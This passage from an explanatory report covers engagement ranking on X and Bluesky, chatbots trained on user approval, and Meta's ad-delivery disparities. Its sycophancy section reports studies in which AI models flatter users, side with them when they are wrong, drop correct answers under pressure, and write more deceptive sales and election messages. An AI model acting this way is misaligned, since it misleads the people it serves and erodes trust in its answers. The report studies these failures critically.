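| Reply, if user and author follow each other | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

The penalty for "not interested" has risen since August, and Mick presents the new figure as harsher. But the weight on likes rose faster, so the penalty has fallen from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times.

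The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one user will take each action, not counts of what other users have done. Many people misread them after the August release and repeated that one report cancels 468 likes, which is 234 divided by 0.5. If the model puts this user's chance of reporting a post at 1 in 10,000, the post loses 0.0234 points, and a 5% chance of a like more than makes up for that by adding 0.025. According to JOPR, rare actions have large weights partly because their probabilities are so small that they would otherwise have no effect.

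X has also begun labelling posts written mainly to get replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies "are not counted when ranking this post". Mick found that the system now looks up these labels while building a feed, but the public code lacks the final switch that would remove the ranking points, so outsiders can't confirm that the rule is active.

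Even a complete list of weights omits the other half of the formula, the probabilities predicted by a model trained on users' behaviour. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questioned how much the code could clarify when the role of X's Grok model was unclear. Researchers have to compare the feeds people receive to find out which posts gain from the ranking.

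### Twitter's feed and a chronological one

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one, using 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and hid them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

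Both lists came from the same person at the same time, so the comparison separates the algorithm's effect from the person's choice of whom to follow. The table shows the main differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings varied in the chronological feed. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Algorithmic feed minus chronological feed |
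|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. The results contradicted one of the hypotheses that Milli and colleagues had registered in advance. They expected the algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, since a company would want people to come back, but readers felt more of every emotion measured. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets.

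Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. The last two rows show that time spent is a poor measure of what people want. Overall, participants wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the tweets they would have seen without it, and they wanted its political tweets less.

The study covered about two weeks more than three years ago, and X has since replaced the ranking model. Participants were also younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more often Democrats (56% versus 43%). The comparison may understate the algorithm's influence, because if users have learned that anger spreads and are posting angrier content, the chronological feed contains more anger too.

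### Replies and stated values on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for the action responsible for such a mismatch. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Each person completed a standard questionnaire on 19 values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism. The researchers then scored the posts in two of each person's feeds for the same values: "For You" and "Following", which shows posts from accounts the person had chosen.

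Posts from followed accounts reflected people's stated values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values than posts that matched them. Likes and reposts mostly went to posts people agreed with, while replies often went to posts they disagreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seems to have learned disproportionately from them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the study as finding that people engage more with content they disagree with. That summary is too broad if the mismatch came mainly from replies.

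The mismatch was larger for Democrats, who more often replied to posts that conflicted with their values and then received more of them. Epstein told 404 Media that the reason is uncertain. X may carry more right-wing posts, or Democrats may be more willing to argue with posts they dislike. The study observed people's feeds without changing them, so it can't separate these explanations or prove that replies caused the mismatch.

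X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, supported part of the account, confirming that the algorithm had once favoured replies. Bier said the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait". X's remedy was to give predicted replies more weight on friends' posts. This can reduce ragebait because posts compete for the same places in the feed, so raising friends' posts pushes strangers' posts down. Bier said a "15x boost" had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no data for the reduction. In JOPR's reading, the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which only quadruples it.

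### A randomised experiment on Bluesky

Researchers outside X can't change its feed for a random half of its users. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets anyone build a feed for it. A team led by William Brady used this to run an experiment over the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, as Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes. The team randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds:

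- an engagement feed that imitated the ranking used by X and Meta;
- a chronological feed;
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which demoted people who post very often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

The team analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. People who used the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, whereas the researchers had expected a different kind of misjudgement.

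The diversified feed had fewer toxic posts and posts expressing outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more. Since that feed changed several things at once, the experiment can't show which change helped. Bluesky's users also lean left, and an imitation of a commercial feed may differ from the real one.

Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence that engagement ranking changes what people see and how they perceive others. The evidence that it changes their own behavior or attitudes is weaker. In Brady's study, the engagement feed had no significant effect on participants' posting, liking or sharing. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months. A later experiment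 on X, published in *Nature*, did find a shift in some political attitudes.

### A model of the feedback loop

Short experiments on a few thousand people miss a slower process, in which the ranking shapes what people click on and their clicks shape the next ranking. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement* (2026), built a mathematical model of this loop. Each user has a view *x* on some question and each news item takes a position *y*, with both scattered around the truth, θ. The loop then runs as follows:

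1. A user clicks on an item. Most users prefer items from their own side, and everyone is likelier to click on items near the top.
2. After reading it, the user may "highlight" the item by liking or sharing it, but only if its position is close to the user's own.
3. The platform adds 1 to the item's popularity for a click alone, or 1 + η for a click with a highlight.
4. The next user sees the items in order of popularity.

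The result depends on who highlights. Germano and colleagues assume that people with more extreme views do so more readily. In the simplest version of their formula, the chance that a user is willing to highlight anything at all is

$$p(x) = 1 - e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x-\hat\theta}{\sigma}\right)^2}$$

where θ̂ is the dividing line between the two sides and σ is the standard deviation of users' views. Someone exactly on the line never highlights. The chance is 39% for someone one standard deviation away and 86% for someone two away.

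If a ranking counts each highlight as η clicks, and μ is an item's expected number of highlights per click, the item's popularity grows roughly in proportion to 1 + ημ. Suppose μ is 0.05 for a moderate item and 0.20 for a partisan one. When η is 0, both gain popularity at the same rate. When η is 10, the partisan item gains popularity twice as fast (3 against 1.5), and when η is 100, three and a half times as fast (21 against 6). The partisan item then moves up the list and gets more clicks, some of which lead to more highlights. As η rises, total engagement increases, and clicks shift from the middle to two clusters on either side of it.

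If everyone were equally willing to highlight, the most highlighted items would be near the centre, where most users are, and a higher η would favour moderate items. The result therefore depends on the assumption that extreme users are more willing to highlight, which has good support for political news on Facebook. Among more than 10 million American users, shares of hard news came disproportionately from the two ends of the political range, while shares of sport and entertainment did not. Another study that Germano and colleagues cite found that extreme articles were about four times as likely to be heavily shared.

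The model's results on misinformation are less certain. The model measures misinformation as an item's distance from the truth, and its main version puts the truth on the line between the two sides, so extreme items are inaccurate by definition. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that the results may change when the truth lies far from that line, as it does when one side of a factual dispute is right.

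They tested the prediction about polarisation on Facebook's 2018 "Meaningful Social Interactions" update, which gave shares and reactions more weight relative to clicks. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, they compared people who got political information online, especially through Facebook, with people who did not. After the update, the first group became more likely to report extreme positions and grew more hostile to the other side, relative to the second. This comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. The update also made rankings more personal, which also increases polarisation in the model, so the survey evidence can't isolate the effect of the weight on shares.

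### Unequal treatment of users and creators

Most of these findings concern distortion. A feed presented as "For You" contains more anger, and more political posts that people don't want, than a feed of the accounts they chose to follow. There is much less evidence on whether engagement ranking treats groups of people unequally.

The most direct evidence on protected characteristics comes from Agan and colleagues' study of Facebook, as summarised by Milli and colleagues. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by what they said they wanted reduced this. Agan and colleagues attribute the difference to quick reactions, which reflect unconscious preferences more than considered judgements do. A preference for one's own group would reduce reach most for creators from small groups, because most of their potential readers belong to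 other groups.

The difference between Democrats and Republicans on X is also a disparity, but its causes are too uncertain to call it unjustified. In Milli and colleagues' earlier data, the algorithm increased partisanship and hostility for both left-leaning and right-leaning users.

The clearest inequality among creators came from paid subscriptions. *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. A higher score helps only when it lifts a post above its competitors, so subscribers did not get two to four times as many readers. The multiplier was separate from the engagement predictions and served the company's commercial interest.

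The August 2026 code also multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, which favours people who already have many followers. An exploration rule partly offsets this by lifting one little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed. By December, according to Mick, the limit was 50,000 followers and Xused the rule to show posts only to people who read the language of the post. Posts with only a picture may be excluded because X can't tell what language they are in.

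None of these rules refers to a creator's race or sex. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, one developer's reading of the code, describes a step that guesses the user's gender and attaches a confidence score. The guess could lead to different feeds for men and women, but the step's presence is not evidence that either group gets a worse one. An audit could test for unequal treatment of creators by publishing identical posts from accounts that differ only in apparent race or sex.

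### The case for engagement ranking

Engagement is a flawed but informative measure of what people want. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones when all topics were counted together. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, note that engagement ranking also helps people cope with more posts than they could read. Every visit produces engagement data, whereas few users answer surveys or press "not interested".

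Critics have sometimes blamed algorithms for people's own choices. Milli and colleagues review research that found viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Many critics had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers there step by step.

A chronological feed has faults of its own. An account that posts fifty times a day takes up fifty times as much space as one that posts once, even if its posts are dull. Someone who checks the feed in the evening may never reach a close friend's news from the morning. The algorithm also still influences a chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that it first showed them.

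What people say they want is also an imperfect guide, since they may give the answer that sounds respectable. Kim and colleagues studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. To reduce the pressure to look good, the researchers asked them to design a feed for an imaginary person. The participants' feeds had more reliable sources than an engagement-maximising one, and the participants found them more satisfying. But the researchers had excluded four people whose choices already matched their stated preferences, so the study can't show how often the two differ.

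### Tested alternatives

Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored the roughly twenty tweets that each participant had rated, giving a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see others like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and it made readers happier.

Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from showing readers fewer tweets by their political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own party fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People's approval can therefore be a biased target too. A similar problem in chatbots is called sycophancy.

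Milli and colleagues avoided much of this with a small change. When several tweets had the same score, they ranked those without hostility towards political opponents first, instead of ordering them at random. The new feed contained far less hostility than either the algorithmic or the chronological one, without showing readers more from their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm. A platform could choose from thousands, including civil posts from opponents that readers might welcome.

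*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but replaces the predicted actions with values. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each of the 19 values that Epstein and colleagues also used. Users set the weights, so they can ask for more posts about caring and fewer about dominance.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested value-based reranking on people's own X feeds in experiments with 141 and 250 participants. Participants saw the reranked and original feeds without labels and could tell which was which, though less reliably when they had combined many values. In 188 of the reranked feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.06 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones).

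The experiments show that the controls work, but they don't show that people are better off after using them for months. Epstein also told 404 Media that feeds built on personal values could become echo chambers. Brady's diversified feed carries less of this risk because it demotes toxic posts and very frequent posters regardless of the reader's preferences.

Platforms may lose less revenue than they fear by improving their feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which demoting posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes had no measurable effect on engagement. But when Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, people spent less time on Facebook and clicked on fewer partisan news stories, so some improvements can reduce revenue.

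Germano and colleagues propose changing the incentive with a tax τ on each highlight. The platform would then choose η to maximise

$$\mathrm{ENG}(\eta) - \tau\, H(\eta)$$

where ENG is total engagement and *H* is the number of highlights. A higher tax makes highlights less profitable, so the platform gives them less weight, and misinformation and polarisation fall in the model. Governments could tax highlights on political posts and leave entertainment alone, although someone would have to decide which posts are political. So far the tax exists only in theory.

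### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates feeds mainly through disclosure, choice and risk assessment. Article 27 requires all but small online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must cover the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform that offers several ways of ranking must let users switch between them directly from the feed.

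Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommendation system that is not based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed of followed accounts is the obvious way to comply. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess every year whether their services endanger fundamental rights, public debate, elections or people's wellbeing, and to take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find. The Act lists changing recommendation systems as one possible step. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

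The Act does not forbid ranking by engagement. Its option without profiling removes personalisation, but the basic loop in Germano and colleagues' model does not depend on personalisation, because everyone sees the same popularity ranking. A platform could therefore satisfy Article 38 with a feed sorted by total likes and shares and still favour the extremes. A chronological feed would avoid that loop, but only for people who choose it.

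The duty to reduce risks under the EU's Digital Services Act can require a platform to change its ranking weights. To enforce it, a regulator has to show how the ranking affects people's feeds, which it can't do from the public code alone. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study such risks. With records of how many people saw each post and how the ranking scored it, researchers could also check whether some groups of creators lose reach for reasons unrelated to what they post.

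## Chatbots trained on user approval

Companies that run feeds infer what people want from their clicks and replies. Chatbot companies can ask users directly which answers they prefer, but approval is an imperfect target, as it was for feeds. A chatbot trained on approval can develop sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. This is a distortion because people who ask for facts or advice expect more than to hear their own views repeated.

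### From ratings to answers

The usual method starts with people comparing two answers to the same question and choosing the better one. The company then fits a reward model to these choices, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the most common version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Suppose two answers are equally clear and polite, but one agrees with the user's mistaken belief and the other corrects it. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. This gap is the agreement bonus, *b*.

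Next, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength β limits how far the chatbot can move from the original model. If the original agreed with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>, training chooses the new probability *p* that maximises

$$b\,p \;-\; \beta\left[\,p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

The first term is the expected bonus, and the bracket measures the distance from the original behaviour. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to *p* is zero:

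$$b - \beta\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\,b/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(*b*/β). With *b* = 0.2, raters lean towards agreement by only five percentage points. If β = 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, so a chatbot that used to agree half the time now agrees about 88% of the time, a rise of 38 points.

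The same bonus would raise an agreement rate of 1% to only 7%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a more general formula and also finds little amplification when the original model is already confident of the facts. Raters who value accuracy can reverse the effect. If a correct answer earns an extra 0.3, correcting the user scores 0.1 more than agreeing, and the agreement rate falls from 50% to 27%.

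To find out which effect is stronger in practice, Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers endorsing the user's error and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger batch made endorsements more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

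Reward models also differ widely in how much a user's suggestion affects them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where they had originally favoured the correct answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, they switched to it in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the reward model and the set of questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

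Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry a particular risk because the person who judges the answer also wrote the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward models more sycophantic than independent raters would, since people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that repeat it. The GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because several things changed at once.

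The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. None of the tests before release specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test could not expose the problem because it relied on user approval, which had helped to cause it.

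After release, the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on the Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

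### Training for hearts, sales and votes

Meta has published a more controlled test of a similar signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on an answer. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

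They then trained three versions of a Llama model. Each gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, while predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on hearts, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell as the weight on hearts rose from zero, and helpfulness fell most in the 0.3 version. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes the 28% gain as coming without a loss of helpfulness or safety.

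The answers also became more cheerful, which is harmless in itself. But a model trained too heavily on users' heart reactions ended its answers with "Bye! Sending Love!", and the reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals because users rarely gave them hearts.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied models that write to win over an audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. A model wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and GPT-4o mini chose between them while playing 20 different people. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choices. Even with instructions to stay truthful, the models usually produced more harmful messages after training:

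| Share of messages with the fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

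El and Zou interpret this as success gained through deception, but two results don't fit that interpretation well. Qwen's misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 15 pitches in 1,024, although its pitches won hardly any more sales. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. More falsehood therefore doesn't always bring more approval, though it didn't reliably reduce approval either. Real people preferred a trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in appeal was not limited to simulated customers.

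### How often chatbots side with users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest measurement of chatbot sycophancy. The 11 models tested, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

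When they explicitly took a side, the models also endorsed harmful plans, such as forging a supervisor's signature, 47% of the time. A typical model explicitly took a side on about a fifth of the 6,560 statements.

A newer model still shows the tendency. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on questions about contested views in language research. Without instructions, the model agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time. A system prompt telling it to put accuracy before agreement reduced this to 54.8%. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the same prompt raised accuracy from 59.6% to 81.9%. The model was therefore able to give many correct answers that it abandoned under pressure without the prompt.

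*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs from people whose chatbot conversations had fed delusions, and found that the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. Because these are extreme cases, the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary users get such messages.

### Preference, trust and judgement

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot that either affirmed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those it affirmed rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, telling participants that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust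 in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

Sycophantic AI can also shift political views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, describes experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that models instructed to be sycophantic sometimes shifted people's attitudes, but standard models had no effect.

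Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the main counter-evidence. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet its advice brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the advice to move people further apart.

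This is probably because slanted advice can still contain useful information. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. A more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it did not leave them further apart than getting no advice.

These findings are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' because the comparisons differ. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a mildly flattering adviser with none. A chatbot can be worse than a candid adviser and still be better than deciding alone. The subject also matters, since a chatbot can contribute facts to an investment problem but gets only one side's account of a quarrel.

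A chatbot that supplies only confirming evidence can hurt people's performance even on a factual task. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Those who saw random examples that fitted the rule found it nearly five times as often as those who used a standard GPT chatbot. Participants who used the standard chatbot did as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses.

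### Adapting to the user or distorting the answer

A good adviser takes account of who is asking. A vegetarian should get different recipes from a meat-eater, and a nurse can follow a more technical explanation of a drug than a child can. Such changes help the user without altering any facts. A chatbot distorts its answers if it gives a socialist and a conservative different figures for last year's inflation rate, or if it rates a business plan more highly when the user says they wrote it.

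Comforting users is harder to separate from judging their disputes, though a chatbot can reassure someone after a quarrel without saying who was right. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users valued its validation as a form of therapy, while others thought its feedback meaningless because it would validate any position. One test in Naveed and Fain's study presents the same conflict from each side in turn, and a chatbot that clears both parties of blame is siding with whoever is speaking.

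Most of these experiments vary the opinion a user states. To learn whether a user's race, sex or education also changes the answers, researchers have to vary that detail alone. This is worth testing because language models have negatively stereotyped people based on their dialect, even when nobody mentioned race.

Sycophancy could also create disparities between groups even if a chatbot agrees equally readily with every opinion. If one group holds a medical misconception more often than another, a chatbot that agrees with users will misinform that group more often. Raters can add to the problem by rewarding answers that match their own views, since the chatbot will then confirm those views for users who share them and disagree more with users who don't.

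### Rating error and commercial pressure

Sycophancy doesn't require a commercial motive. Raters may prefer a supportive answer out of politeness, or because they share the user's mistake, and the reward model then learns to favour such answers even though nobody intended it. One of the reward models that *One Bias After Another* tested came from a non-profit, the Allen Institute for AI. It abandoned correct answers to maths questions 76% of the time when the user suggested wrong ones.

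Commercial pressure can influence which signals a company uses and whether it corrects the resulting bias. Companies that sell subscriptions or chatbot advertising earn more when users return. Meta's researchers checked how users' heart reactions related to retention before training on them, and OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to its testers' doubts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

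But users don't always prefer more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the deliberately sycophantic versions no higher than the standard one. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and satisfying than the others, and as less trustworthy than the standard one, although their emails in a writing task were no worse with it. A company that follows user ratings therefore has a reason to keep the current level of sycophancy, but not to increase it.

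Rating errors explain how the bias begins better than commercial interest does, but commercial interest helps explain why it lasts. There is little evidence about companies' motives, because outsiders can't see how they weigh a model's popularity against its accuracy.

### What laboratories have changed

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to consider blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials look good, and to give testers' impressions more weight. It also planned to reward long-term satisfaction more heavily and to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. That control could help people who want criticism, but it also lets others choose more flattery.

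Scores on prepared prompts have improved. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main version and 4 for its reasoning version (lower is better). Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend over time. GPT-5.4-mini's results show that at least some recent models still have the problem.

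The easiest remedy is a system prompt that puts accuracy first, if a company will accept lower ratings. Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead, by subtracting just enough reward from answers that endorse a false belief to stop training from making them more common. This requires software that can reliably detect such answers, even when they agree only by implication. *One Bias After Another* tried suppressing the part of a reward model's internal representation that tracks agreement with the user. On one set of questions, this cut the rate at which one reward model abandoned correct answers from 37% to 16%, but on maths questions it raised the Allen Institute model's rate from 76% to 89%.

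## Advertising auctions that show jobs and housing unequally

Social media companies earn money by selling advertisers some of the time people spend on their feeds. An advertiser first sets a target audience, such as every adult in the United States. The platform then decides which of those people see the ad, a choice known as ad delivery. An employer can therefore target all adults and still reach mostly men. Such a disparity does little harm for a shampoo ad, but someone who never sees a job ad is less likely to apply for the job.

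### How an ad wins a place

Whenever Facebook has a free slot on someone's screen, it holds an auction among the ads whose target audience includes that person. The ad with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule used by Facebook's owner, Meta:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

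The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score rates the ad's content, including its text and picture. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Meta bid for them, so Meta's software supplies all three numbers.

Two hypothetical cases show how this rule can keep an ad aimed at everyone from reaching women. In both, the bid is 10 and the quality score is 0.

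| Case | Group | Predicted action rate | Ad's total value | Best rival's value | Ad shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men | 2% | 0.20 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 1 | Women | 1% | 0.10 | 0.15 | No |
| 2 | Men | 2% | 0.20 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 2 | Women | 2% | 0.20 | 0.25 | No |

In case 1, the platform predicts that women are less likely than men to click. In case 2, it predicts that both are equally likely to click, but other advertisers bid more to reach women, perhaps because they sell cosmetics or baby clothes. Correcting a faulty prediction could remove the disparity in case 1 but not in case 2. A richer advertiser could overcome either disparity by bidding more than 15 in case 1 or more than 12.5 in case 2.

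### The price of reaching women

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker drew attention to the effect of ad prices with a field test of ads for careers in science and technology. Facebook consistently showed the ads to more men than women, although it had more female users and women were more likely to click, according to *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) by Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that women cost more to reach, so the ads lost more of the auctions for women.

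Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. In one test, they ran the same ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50 to see whether the budget affected who saw it. The audience was more than 55% male with the smallest budgets and less than 45% male with the largest. The correlation between the budget and the share of men was −0.88 when they targeted everyone in the United States and −0.73 when they targeted a smaller random sample.

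The result fits the price explanation, because a $1 budget can be spent entirely on the cheapest viewers, while a $50 budget has to cover some expensive ones. But it doesn't rule out prediction, because a small budget also goes first to the people the platform thinks are most likely to click. If the platform expected more clicks from men, the audience would change in the same way. Lambrecht and Tucker's case for a price effect is stronger on this point, because the women who saw their ads clicked more often than the men did.

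### What the platform predicts from a picture

To study prediction, Ali and colleagues ran a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad with the same budget, both aimed at adults of either sex. The bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% male, and the cosmetics ad's audience was over 90% female.

The picture caused most of the difference. When the two ads contained only a link and a blank picture, their audiences were 48% and 40% male. Adding text or a headline changed little, but adding the picture alone produced the full skew. When the researchers swapped the pictures, the skew shrank, and the cosmetics text with a bodybuilding picture reached an audience split almost evenly between men and women.

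In another test, the researchers ran the original ads for six and a half hours before swapping the pictures. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women seeing the ads had reversed. Men's and women's click rates hadn't changed significantly, so viewers' reactions were unlikely to have caused the reversal.

Ali and colleagues suspected that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures itself. They took five pictures that would stereotypically appeal to men and five that would stereotypically appeal to women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. A person saw only a white square, but the file still contained the original picture's data. They ran all 20 pictures at the same time as five truly blank ones, with identical text.

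| Target audience | Men's share, "male" pictures | Men's share, "female" pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of users | 43% | 39% |
| All US users | 58% | 44% |

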